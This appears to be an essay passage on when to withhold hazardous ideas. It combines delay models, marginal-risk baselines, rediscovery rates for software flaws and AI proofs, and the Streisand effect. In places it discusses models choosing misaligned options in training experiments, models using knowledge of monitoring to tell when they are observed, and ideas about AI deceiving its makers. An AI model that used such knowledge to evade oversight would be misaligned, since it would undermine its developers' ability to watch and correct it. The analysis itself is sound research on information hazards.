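For concerns about how an AI will behave, the relevant text is everything the model has read about AIs. Tice and colleagues varied how much of that text was good or bad. They built their ordinary version from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Their filter for writing about AI removed about 9 percent of the documents, a similar share to the biology filter, but the model trained on the rest still chose the misaligned option in nearly a third of cases. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, it makes sense that removing text works better against knowledge than against behaviour, because a model can't state a fact it has never read about but still has to choose something when it faces an unfamiliar dilemma.

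The experiment gives a rough idea of how little effect one document has. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.4 million documents in which an AI took the bad option, an average of 2,780 for each of 2,671 test scenarios. These documents produced the rise of six percentage points in bad choices. If every document about a scenario contributed equally, each would raise the model's rate of bad choices in that scenario by about 0.002 percentage points.

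Some texts probably affect a model more than others. The first account of a new kind of misbehaviour may have more effect than the thousandth, and an influential essay can enter the training data many times as people quote and repost it. A text's effect also depends on when in training the developer uses it, which the author cannot control. When the team added documents about well-behaved AIs only near the end of training, the effect was similar to spreading ten times as much text throughout.

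The effect of scale is also uncertain, because commercial developers train on far more text than the 550 billion tokens in this experiment. If the effect depends on the proportion of bad examples, a single essay makes almost no difference, as Turner argued. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity of bad examples might be enough, however much other text there is. Even then, one author's silence would matter only if that quantity were very small, and the experiment provides no evidence that it is.

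One more general document about how AI might go wrong probably changes almost nothing. Authors who are still uneasy could change how they write instead of whether they publish. Many of the documents that improved behaviour described an AI that considered the harmful option and then rejected it, so a document can discuss a danger and still set a good example. One such essay would have an equally tiny effect, but it takes the author little effort.

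With specific technical details, however, the danger lies in what the model knows, so the results of O'Brien and colleagues are the better guide. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter some writing about how they monitor models, because a model could use it to work out when somebody is observing its reasoning. A single document may be enough to inform a model that finds it while searching. The thousands of existing essays about deceptive AI do not contain a new detail of this sort, so they are not a reason to publish it.

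## Calculating the difference that withholding makes

Several methods can estimate how much harm publishing an idea would add to what would happen anyway, and their estimates for the same idea can differ.

The quickest method is a rule of thumb from Convergence Analysis, a research group. Aird (2020), in *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do*, advises researchers to ask first how potent a piece of information is (how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long). If it is potent, they should consider its counterfactual rarity, or how rare it would be if they withheld it. Withholding deserves serious thought only if both are high. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent, but everyone knows it, so controlling uranium makes more sense than keeping quiet.

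The rule helps decide when to think harder, but it is too coarse to settle a decision. It counts everyone who has the idea, whether or not they would misuse it. If the refund fraud method were common knowledge among security researchers but unknown to fraudsters, the rule could make publishing it look safe when it wasn't. Rarity also doesn't distinguish people who have the idea today from people who will have it soon. Withholding can't stop those who already have it, but there may be time to build a defence against the others.

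### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe consider misusers and defenders separately. They ask whether each group would get the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether those who read the publication could use it. For misusers, the second question depends on whether they follow and understand research in the field, and on how much money, equipment and further knowledge they would need.

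The two halves define what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where publication makes the most difference. A state with a large AI laboratory may be above the zone because it would have found the idea itself, while someone who can't follow the paper is below it.

The zone is wider when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, because nearly everyone able to use it gains from reading about it. The zone also widens when an idea takes little skill to apply, as with a software flaw for which ready-made attack code exists. The zone for the refund fraud method therefore includes people with little skill.

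Different parts of a publication help different people. The insight is most useful to skilled readers who had almost reached it. They could write the code themselves after reading the paper, so releasing it helps them little, but less skilled readers may depend on it. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. A researcher who publishes the paper but withholds the code protects mainly against less skilled misusers. This may still be worthwhile, since there are usually many more of them.

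Language models probably move both edges of the zone, since they help people apply published ideas and also come up with ideas without reading them in a publication. Publishing an idea is worst when a model can explain it well once somebody names it but would not suggest it otherwise.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The Goldilocks zone identifies who gains from a publication but not how much harm they would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the extent to which its release raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. The definition works equally well for a published idea.

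The assessment has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without the release, and sets out the defences against it. The analyst then presents evidence that the release adds to the risk, considers how easily new defences could appear, and states what is uncertain. Six of the seven earlier studies checked against these steps did not complete every one.

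Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same ones. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model let someone with no particular skill produce them on an ordinary laptop. A harm that is already possible can therefore become much more common when it gets easier. In judging software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, which is harder to assume now that AI agents find flaws cheaply.

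Every estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI used the second kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), comparing its open-weight model with models that anyone could already use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the first kind in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, where the baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

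A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten publications in a row each raise a risk by 5 percent over its previous level, the last looks as harmless as the first, but together they raise the risk by 63 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this kind of accumulation. A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make almost any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. The present is still the right baseline for a single decision about withholding, because withholding an idea cannot remove what is already public. A fixed baseline helps show when a series of small additions has become dangerous.

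Even against today's baseline, an idea that is available elsewhere can have a marginal risk well above zero. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine the claim that a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. They argue that, for misuse, this is true only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. These conditions apply to ideas too. A fraudster may not have heard of the earlier blog post, may find it too hard to follow, or may need both it and the new article.

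### A model of delay

None of these measures shows how long a delay must last to be useful. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that if an honest researcher finds a software flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins until attackers rediscover the flaw or another researcher discloses it. A simple model can quantify this reasoning.

Suppose no misuser has the idea yet. Once misusers have it, they do harm at a rate of h per year until someone builds a defence, which takes D years. Other researchers would publish the same idea at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, so the average wait for someone else to publish it is 1/λ years, or six months if λ is 2.

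If the researcher publishes today, misusers and defenders both start today. Misuse continues until the defence is ready, so the total harm is hD. If the researcher instead withholds the idea but privately tells the defenders today, the defence is ready just as soon, but misuse starts only when someone else publishes. If nobody publishes before the defence is ready, there is no harm.

Withholding therefore averts the harm of each day, up to time D, on which the idea is still unpublished. The chance that nobody else has published by time t is e^(−λt), which starts at 1 and shrinks by the same proportion every month. Multiplying this chance by h and adding up the results from today until time D gives the expected harm averted:

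h ∫₀ᴰ e^(−λt) dt = h(1 − e^(−λD))/λ

Dividing by hD gives the share of the harm averted, (1 − e^(−λD))/(λD). This share depends only on λD, the ratio of the time a defence takes to the average wait for another publication.

| Rate λ | Average wait for another publication | Time to build a defence | Share of harm averted | Days of misuse averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 17 years | 1 year | 97% | 354 of 365 |
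| 6 | 2 months | 1 year | 17% | 61 of 365 |
| 6 | 2 months | 1 month | 79% | 24 of 30 |

Measured rediscovery rates for software flaws vary widely, so the two values of λ represent a slow rate and a fast one. Even when someone else will publish within months, withholding can prevent most of the harm if the defence is quick. But a quick defence also limits the harm from publishing, so the 79 percent in the last row represents fewer days of misuse prevented than the 17 percent above it.

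The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough guide to the current value of λ for AI capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If these lags are treated as average waits, λ is between about 1.7 and 3. With a year to build a defence, withholding would then avert between 32 and 48 percent of the harm. Commey warns, however, that a particular misuser's wait for a substitute may be shorter or longer than the lag between releases. Some may steal a model sooner, and others may lack the computers to run one even after its release.

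If no defence will ever exist, the formula reduces to h/λ, and withholding achieves only an average delay of 1/λ years, which is 17 years in the slow case and two months in the fast one. This may be true of some ideas that speed up dangerous capabilities, if nobody can build a safeguard that makes the faster progress harmless. The delay might still be valuable. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's ability to limit the damage from a dangerous capability depends on how long governments know about it before it reaches malicious or irresponsible people.

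The time a defence takes is usually uncertain too. Commey's model of open-weight releases treats both this time and the time misusers take to get a substitute as random. If defenders finish at an average rate of d per year and misusers get a substitute at rate λ, the chance that defenders finish first is d/(d + λ), provided that the developer never makes the model public. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and misusers three months, so the chance is one in nine, however long the developer waits. If the defence time in the simpler model is random in the same way, the share of harm averted is also d/(d + λ), and the percentages in the table become 94, 14 and 67. Uncertainty about the defence time therefore makes withholding somewhat less valuable but does not change the overall conclusion.

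### Silence without a warning

All of these figures assume that the researcher warns defenders privately. If the researcher tells nobody, defenders and misusers learn of the idea at the same time, when someone else publishes it. Misuse then lasts D years, just as it would have if the researcher had published today. Silence postpones the harm by 1/λ years on average but doesn't shorten it. A delay of seventeen years might be long enough for better technology to make the idea harmless, but two months probably isn't.

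Withholding an idea can also do more harm than publishing it, because misusers may find it and keep it to themselves. Rescorla's paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* distinguishes private exploitation, by the discoverer or a small group, from exploitation by attackers in general after disclosure. During private exploitation, defenders who don't know about the security hole aren't working on a fix.

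Suppose misusers would find the idea privately at a rate of p per year. The chance that they find it before anyone publishes is p/(p + λ). If they do, they have it to themselves for another 1/λ years on average, so silence adds hp/(λ(p + λ)) to the expected harm. When p and λ are both 0.5 and a defence takes one year, silence leads to an average of two years of misuse, while publishing leads to one. If the private group does only a tenth as much harm per year as misusers in general, silence leads to the equivalent of 1.1 years. The extra 0.1 years might be acceptable in exchange for postponing most of the harm.

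A private warning removes this disadvantage, because defenders start today and misuse cannot last longer than it would have after publication. This holds only if the people who receive the warning can protect everyone as quickly as they would if the idea were public. If they can protect only 60 percent of the possible victims, the formula applies only to those victims, and the rest are no better off than if the researcher had said nothing.

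Commey's main result concerns a similar imbalance. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the same capability, so it gives well-equipped misusers an advantage if they find a substitute faster than defenders do. If defenders find one faster, releasing the model can help misusers more. In one of Commey's examples, misusers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months, so after one year an immediate release has added about 3.7 times as much capability to misusers as to defenders. Commey counts opportunistic misusers separately because they may have almost no other way to get the capability and could gain its full benefit from a public release.

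### Misusers who already have the idea

Some misusers may already have the idea before the researcher decides whether to withhold it. Let s be their share of the potential harm. Withholding doesn't affect them, so with a private warning the harm averted falls to (1 − s)h(1 − e^(−λD))/λ. We define s as a share of harm rather than of people because one capable group might do more damage than a thousand amateurs.

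These early holders make withholding much more harmful if the researcher gives no warning. They can use the idea until someone else publishes it and the defenders catch up, which adds sh/λ to the expected harm. When s is 20 percent and λ is 0.059, that equals 3.4 years of misuse at the full rate. Complete silence is harmful here because of the same low λ that makes withholding with a warning so effective: nobody else is likely to alert the defenders for many years.

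Visible secrecy can raise λ, because people who learn that someone is hiding an idea may start to look for it. The refund fraud case illustrates both effects, with invented numbers. Suppose the companies that supply the shops' AI agents need three months to fix them, and someone else would publish the method after six months on average. If the researcher warns the companies privately, withholding the method averts 79 percent of the harm. If fraudsters who account for 30 percent of the harm already have the method, the figure falls to 55 percent. If the researcher also announces that a dangerous method exists, and the resulting search cuts the average wait to a month and a half, the figure falls to 30 percent.

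### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that misuse starts at full strength on the day of publication. In practice, misusers may take months to notice an idea and learn to apply it. If that takes them a year and a defence takes six months, publishing does no harm, and a long period of secrecy serves little purpose. Commey's simulations include such delays. Under their standard assumptions, immediate release with safeguards did better than early access for defenders, but only when defenders could put the released model to use sooner than sophisticated misusers could.

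Harm may also come as a single catastrophe rather than a steady flow. One can then read h as the yearly chance of the catastrophe multiplied by its size, but this average doesn't reflect that the catastrophe would be irreversible. For writing that might affect how AI systems behave, the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that h is close to zero for a single document, in which case the model adds little.

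Treating λ as constant is another simplification. A new AI model that can work out the idea would put it within many people's reach on the same day, a common shock that Commey's model also leaves out. λ will probably rise as AI does more research, so an estimate from last year may be much too low.

The time a defence takes can depend on how the researcher withholds. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the period before disclosure as affecting how quickly the software's maker produces a fix and how good the fix is. A private warning without a deadline might therefore lengthen D. The warning might also leak, which would raise λ or give the idea directly to misusers.

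The model omits the benefits of publication besides defence, such as helping other research. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their framework, which has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk. The risk can also change later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison made at the time of release does not settle how much harm may follow, because other people can modify a released model and weaken its protections. They can similarly improve a published idea.

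The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody has measured most of the inputs. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated misusers need to find a substitute and how many attackers would act only after an easy public release. Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Permanently controlled access was best in 8 percent of cases when the assumptions covered a narrow range and in 32 percent when they covered a wide one.

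Rough guesses may still be enough at the extremes. With a private warning and no early holders, withholding averts more than 90 percent of the harm if a defence takes less than a fifth of the average wait for another publication, and less than 10 percent if the defence takes more than ten times that wait. Between these extremes, the decision depends on estimates that a researcher can't make with much confidence.

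The rate λ also depends partly on whether other researchers decide to publish, and they may be making the same calculation. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore publication by others. Here that means leaving it out of λ, which credits withholding with averting much more harm.

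## How soon someone else finds the same idea

Premise 2 is that people who lack an idea will soon get it from someone else. For that to happen, somebody must find the idea independently and then tell others. Somebody may find an idea years before telling others, and most of the evidence records only the telling.

### Discoveries that happen more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton thought repeated discovery was the normal pattern in science. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he counted 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, 179 of them made by exactly two people. He suspected that many other discoveries had only one discoverer because everyone else working on the problem heard the news and gave up, which would mean that repeats are even more common than the record suggests. But Merton collected only discoveries with more than one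 discoverer, so we can't tell from his count what share of all ideas a second person would have reached, or how quickly.

Structural biology has better records of the people who came second. Biologists who have worked out a protein's shape deposit it in a shared database, where it stays confidential until they publish. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these entries to identify both the winners and losers of races to the same structure. Losing made a team only about 2.5 percentage points less likely to publish. So when a rival has nearly finished, one team's silence delays the result by little more than the time between the two papers. But protein structures are well suited to races, because biologists broadly agree on which ones are worth having and use standard methods to get them. When an idea is a less obvious target, there may be no second team working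 on it.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Outsiders sometimes rediscover what a government or company has kept secret, and the gap between the two dates is how long rediscovery took. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, public-key cryptography, in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced essentially the same method as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997.

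The general idea stayed out of public view for six years and the practical method for four. GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, but for most of that time it was hiding only that it had been first.

The other secret lasted much longer. In 1974 IBM engineers were designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. They and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that compares how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. IBM made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after talks with the NSA, kept quiet about the reason. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack 16 years later, in 1990, although the cipher had been public for most of that time and many people had studied the features that made it resistant. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, gave IBM's account in 1994.

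Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s, which probably helped both secrets last. Both cases are also famous because the secrets lasted. Historians would be unlikely to write about a secret that outsiders rediscovered within a month, so these intervals are weak evidence of how long rediscovery usually takes. They also measure only the time until publication, and another intelligence agency could have found either idea earlier and kept it to itself.

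### Counting rediscovered software flaws

Studies of software flaws come closer to measuring a rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else independently finds the same thing. Andy Ozment made an early estimate in 2005, in reply to Rescorla's doubts about the value of looking for flaws. According to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), he checked how often Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one finder and got just under 8 percent. Two larger studies appeared in 2017, and their results seemed to conflict.

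In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 software flaws that were deliberately kept secret. The data came from a private group that had turned the flaws into working attacks. An owner who checked this collection once a year and threw out every flaw that outsiders had made public would lose 5.76 percent of it in the median year. Over the 14 years covered by the data, outsiders found and publicised about 40 percent.

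Herr and colleagues searched software makers' records for serious flaws that two different parties had reported. The first version of their study covered more than 4,300 flaws and, as Naked Security reported, put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent within a year. That estimate was too high because Google's automatic testing system had filed many of the duplicate reports for its Chrome browser, and sometimes one person had reported the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the mistake in *What You See Is What You Get*, and the team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. The table uses the revised figures.

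| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200 in a private collection, 2002–2016 | 2,679 in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw to the software's maker |
| When counting stops | At the end of the data, up to 14 years later | When a fix becomes public |
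| Result | 5.76 percent in a year | 12.7 percent overall, from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android |

Part of the gap may come from the choice of statistic. Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a secret flaw lasts before an outsider publicises it, using the 127 flaws with good enough dates, and got an average of 6.9 years. If the risk of discovery stays constant over time, as they assumed, this means that outsiders publicise between 13 and 14 percent of the flaws each year, slightly more than the overall rate in the other study. The 5.76 percent is lower partly because it is the median of yearly figures that varied a great deal. The calculation behind it also seems to treat flaws of unknown status as still secret.

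The studies still disagree about the first few months. Herr and colleagues found that a second party had reported 9.5 percent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of Android flaws within three months. Ablon and Bogart directly counted only 0.87 percent within 90 days, and even their average life of 6.9 years for a flaw implies only about 3.5 percent over the same period.

This difference probably reflects who was looking, and how. Many of the people who report flaws to software makers use automatic testing tools on the same popular programs, often for a reward. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for other kinds of flaws with other techniques, so the two groups seldom find the same ones. They add that even deeply buried flaws could often be rediscovered if everyone searched the same way. When the private group bought flaws from outside sellers, the purchases lasted only 1.4 years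 on average. Easy flaws are also rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next category down.

Individual flaws varied widely around the average. A quarter of the private group's flaws became public within about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that predicted which flaws would last, such as the type of flaw or whether the program's code was open to inspection, and found none that clearly did. They studied only 127 flaws, so they could have missed a real pattern. Still, someone keeping a flaw secret had no obvious way to tell whether it would last.

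Both studies also miss people who find a flaw and keep it secret, and these people matter most if they are criminals or spies. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody can use one group's collection to calculate how often outsiders find the same flaws, since that would require knowing what every other group has found. This is a fair criticism of RAND's wording, because the study measured how often outsiders made a flaw public, which sets only a lower limit on how often they found it. Hackers exposed another secret collection when they leaked some of the NSA's attack tools. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but five flaws are too few to establish a rate.

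The 12.7 percent figure also misses later rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. More than 60 percent of the recorded rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, though this is partly because the easier flaws are found first. For Chrome, 6.9 percent of flaws had a second finder within a month. If that pace had continued, others would have found more than half of Chrome's flaws within a year. The true figure for a flaw that stays secret and unfixed probably lies between 12.7 percent and that estimate.

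Mistakes in the records can make the figure too high as well as too low. Some second finders may have been following the first, because a well-known researcher who announces one flaw in a program attracts others to it, and counting them makes the figure too high. Missing finders make it too low. OpenSSL's records, for example, credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for years until two teams independently found it without AI, within days of each other, in 2014.

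This uncertainty has a limited effect on the decision to withhold. In the delay model, with a private warning and a defence that takes a year, withholding averts 89 to 97 percent of the harm at any rediscovery rate from 5.76 to 21.9 percent a year. Even if rediscovery continued at its first-month pace all year, withholding would avert 67 percent of the harm for Chrome flaws and 46 percent for Android flaws.

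### When AI does the looking

AI seems to have made these rates outdated. In May 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, added rules for people who use AI to find bugs. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* attributes the change to a recent flood of bug reports, many of them from AI. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation requires anyone who finds a bug with AI's help to treat it as public, because in the security team's experience several researchers find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-found bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

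Under the policy, the bug's existence counts as public, but a reporter should still hold back the reproducer, which is the code that triggers the bug and the easiest way to exploit it. The reporter should mention that a reproducer exists and give it to the developers privately if they ask.

The Linux team receives the reports, so it is in a good position to notice duplicates. But it gave no figures, so "often" could mean a third of AI-found bugs or nearly all of them. In the delay model, if another researcher takes a week on average to report the same bug and a fix takes a month, withholding prevents about 23 percent of the harm, or roughly a week of misuse. That may still be worthwhile for a bug in software that millions of people use.

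### Two proofs in four hours

A similar coincidence occurred in mathematics in November 2026, with a problem that had been open for 47 years. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that nobody could ever find the permanent quickly using only addition and multiplication, a claim mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP.

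Anthropic published a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI published another about four hours later. The proofs, which the companies' models produced, use similar ideas but differ at some key steps, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the calculation for a table with n rows must grow roughly like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI's result is therefore weaker, which is some evidence that the company had not simply reworked Anthropic's paper.

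The four hours between the two publications are a poor measure of rediscovery, because OpenAI dated its result to 6 November, 17 days before it published. Anthropic may have had its proof for some time too. The gap therefore depends on when each company chose to publish, and OpenAI may have hurried because Anthropic had gone first. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the same two companies had already announced disproofs of another famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on a single day, 26 October. The timing of discovery alone is unlikely to explain two same-day coincidences within a month. It seems more likely that each company had finished work waiting and watched what the other was doing.

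Release timing can't explain everything, though. After 47 years without a proof, two companies each had one, possibly within a few weeks of each other. This is also a rare direct example of counterfactual publication, in which someone else publishes the idea if the first finder stays silent. OpenAI had the result on 6 November, and its silence, whatever the reason, kept the result from the public for 17 days.

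Part of the explanation is that both companies had the same goal. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in December that AI companies seem particularly keen to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Many experts had seen Valiant's conjecture as a step towards settling it, so any company with a strong enough model was likely to try the conjecture. Aaronson thought the two proofs' techniques looked similar and noted that neither used the elaborate programme that mathematicians had built to attack a closely related question. Models trained on much the same literature may tend to try the same approaches.

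### The same model and the same question

A smaller result from July 2026 shows the role of shared tools more clearly. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two papers on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two readable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at different University of California campuses, wrote the other. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart.

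Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute earlier that month, and both teams gave it to the same new OpenAI model. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it in between, whereas Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system that proposes and criticises solutions. A mutual acquaintance noticed the overlap before either paper was public, so neither team was responding to the other's publication.

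Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. With the new model, both teams had an answer about two weeks after hearing the question. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap, since anyone could have used the same model. The model began with a construction that other researchers had published earlier that year, so its main contribution was to prove that an existing scheme was more secure than anyone had shown. Much of the idea was already in circulation, and the new model could answer the obvious question that remained.

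Some apparent rediscoveries may be leaks. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to solve several problems about the motion of fluids. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a solution to a closely related, more famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba. But Buckmaster alleged that rumours of his method had reached OpenAI before he could publish, according to Scientific American. If that is true, the case is weak evidence about independent discovery, but it suggests that an unpublished idea can spread through gossip and that a strong model can quickly use a hint.

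News reports also favour coincidences, since a discovery gets no extra attention for having been made by only one team. In the same post, Aaronson mentions a new algorithm for a classic problem about networks. He describes only one team, which credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model. The most useful figure would be the share of all AI-produced results that a second team reaches within, say, three months, but nobody has published it.

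### Hazardous ideas about AI

Rediscovery is fast for software bugs and mathematical conjectures because everyone can see the target and a computer can check whether an attempt has worked. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Hazardous ideas about AI share these two features to varying degrees.

Every developer wants a cheaper way to train models and can measure whether a method works, although the tests may take weeks and a lot of computing power. Several companies could find the same method within months of each other, but they might all keep it secret for commercial reasons. If they did, the lack of a published paper would be poor evidence that rivals don't have the idea.

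The refund fraud method has a clear goal and is easy to test, since a fraudster only needs to buy something and make a false claim. But a fraudster still has to think of asking a model about it, and existing models may be able to answer many questions that nobody has asked. When OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten major problems, people tried other models on the same problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi concluded that there had been a "mathematical proofs overhang", meaning that the other models could already have found proofs if someone had known which problems to try. If the same is true of fraud, the idea could stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly once someone names the target.

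Ideas about how an AI might deceive its makers are probably the slowest to be rediscovered. They often begin with a question nobody had asked, and there may be no quick way to check the answer. This is a guess, because no study has measured how soon any kind of AI research idea is rediscovered.

A researcher can at least consider how they got the idea. If a public model produced it in reply to an ordinary question, the Linux rule is a sensible default. If it came from confidential records, an accident or years of unusual experience, the speed of AI-assisted mathematics is weaker evidence that someone else is close to finding it.

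Even an idea that models can't yet find may not stay secret for long, as the encryption problem shows. An author withholding such an idea should therefore test each major new model by asking about it. Companies may find the idea earlier with unreleased models, just as Anthropic used an internal version of Claude to prove Valiant's conjecture.

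## When suppression spreads an idea

How soon someone else finds an idea depends partly on how many people are looking for it, and trying to hide it can lead more people to look. This is the worry in the second half of premise 3, that silence may draw attention to the idea. Its best-known form is the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information spreads it further.

The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand. In February 2003 she sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman and Pictopia.com, a company that sold photos online, for $50 million because a public website showed a picture of her house in Malibu. The picture was one of thousands in a record of the California coastline. According to *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015), it had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by Streisand's own lawyers, and more than 420,000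 within a month of the publicity. The court dismissed the case that December, and the blogger Mike Masnick coined the name in 2005.

The picture was just as public before the lawsuit as afterwards, and anyone could have found it and looked at it without any skill. The lawsuit changed only how much attention it got.

### Why hiding something can attract attention

Suppression can spread information for several reasons. An attempt to silence somebody is itself news, especially if the target is much weaker. When McDonald's sued two British activists over a leaflet about the company, the case became the centre of an international campaign. Suppression also suggests that the information is worth having, since people seldom work hard to hide something worthless. And many people resent being forbidden to read something, so they look for it or pass it on in protest. After the American government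 pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, activists set up hundreds of copies of its website.

In 2009 Trafigura, a commodity trading company, obtained a court order that stopped the British press from reporting a question in Parliament about toxic waste in the Ivory Coast. The order also banned any mention of the order itself. *The Guardian* then reported that it had been barred from covering a parliamentary question, but did not name the company, the subject or the member of Parliament. Twitter users worked out all three overnight, and by midday Trafigura had given up. The newspaper had revealed only that a secret existed, but that was enough for people to find it because the question was already in Parliament's public records.

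Jansen and Martin describe five tactics that censors use to avoid this backlash. Censors hide what they are doing, discredit the person they are silencing, or describe their action as more harmless than it is. They also use courts and official procedures to make the censorship look fair, and they threaten or reward the people involved. Governments can do all of these things, but Streisand could do little once the press had noticed the lawsuit. Hiding the censorship is often the most effective tactic, because people can't be angry about censorship they haven't heard of. Opponents of censorship therefore try above all to publicise it.

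### The cases nobody hears about

Such stories go back at least to the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that people eagerly read certain banned works while owning them was dangerous and forgot them once they were easy to get. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a journal note from October 1877, reports that a book in England had sold 500 copies before prosecutors tried to suppress it and 125,000 since.

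A collection of such stories can't show how often suppression backfires. When suppression works, few people learn of the information or the attempt, so nobody adds the case to the list. Jansen and Martin compare relying on such a list to studying only successful companies to learn what makes a company succeed. They think powerful censors usually win, and that the exceptions become famous because they are surprising.

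Jansen and Martin look for counterexamples among secrets that lasted for years and then came out. For about 15 years, American officials denied that the CIA had plotted with the mafia to kill Fidel Castro, and they dismissed the reporters who pursued the rumours as cranks. A Senate investigation confirmed the plot in 1975. Another of their examples is closer to an idea that already circulates. In 1996 Nicky Hager, an investigator in New Zealand, published a book about Echelon, a secret system that the United States and four allies used to intercept communications. The book reached only a small audience. A later report to the European Parliament got some press coverage, but most of the public knew nothing about such programmes until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, 17 years after Hager's book came out.

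These cases prove that suppression does not always backfire, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. That would take a list of suppression attempts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### Banned books and jailed critics

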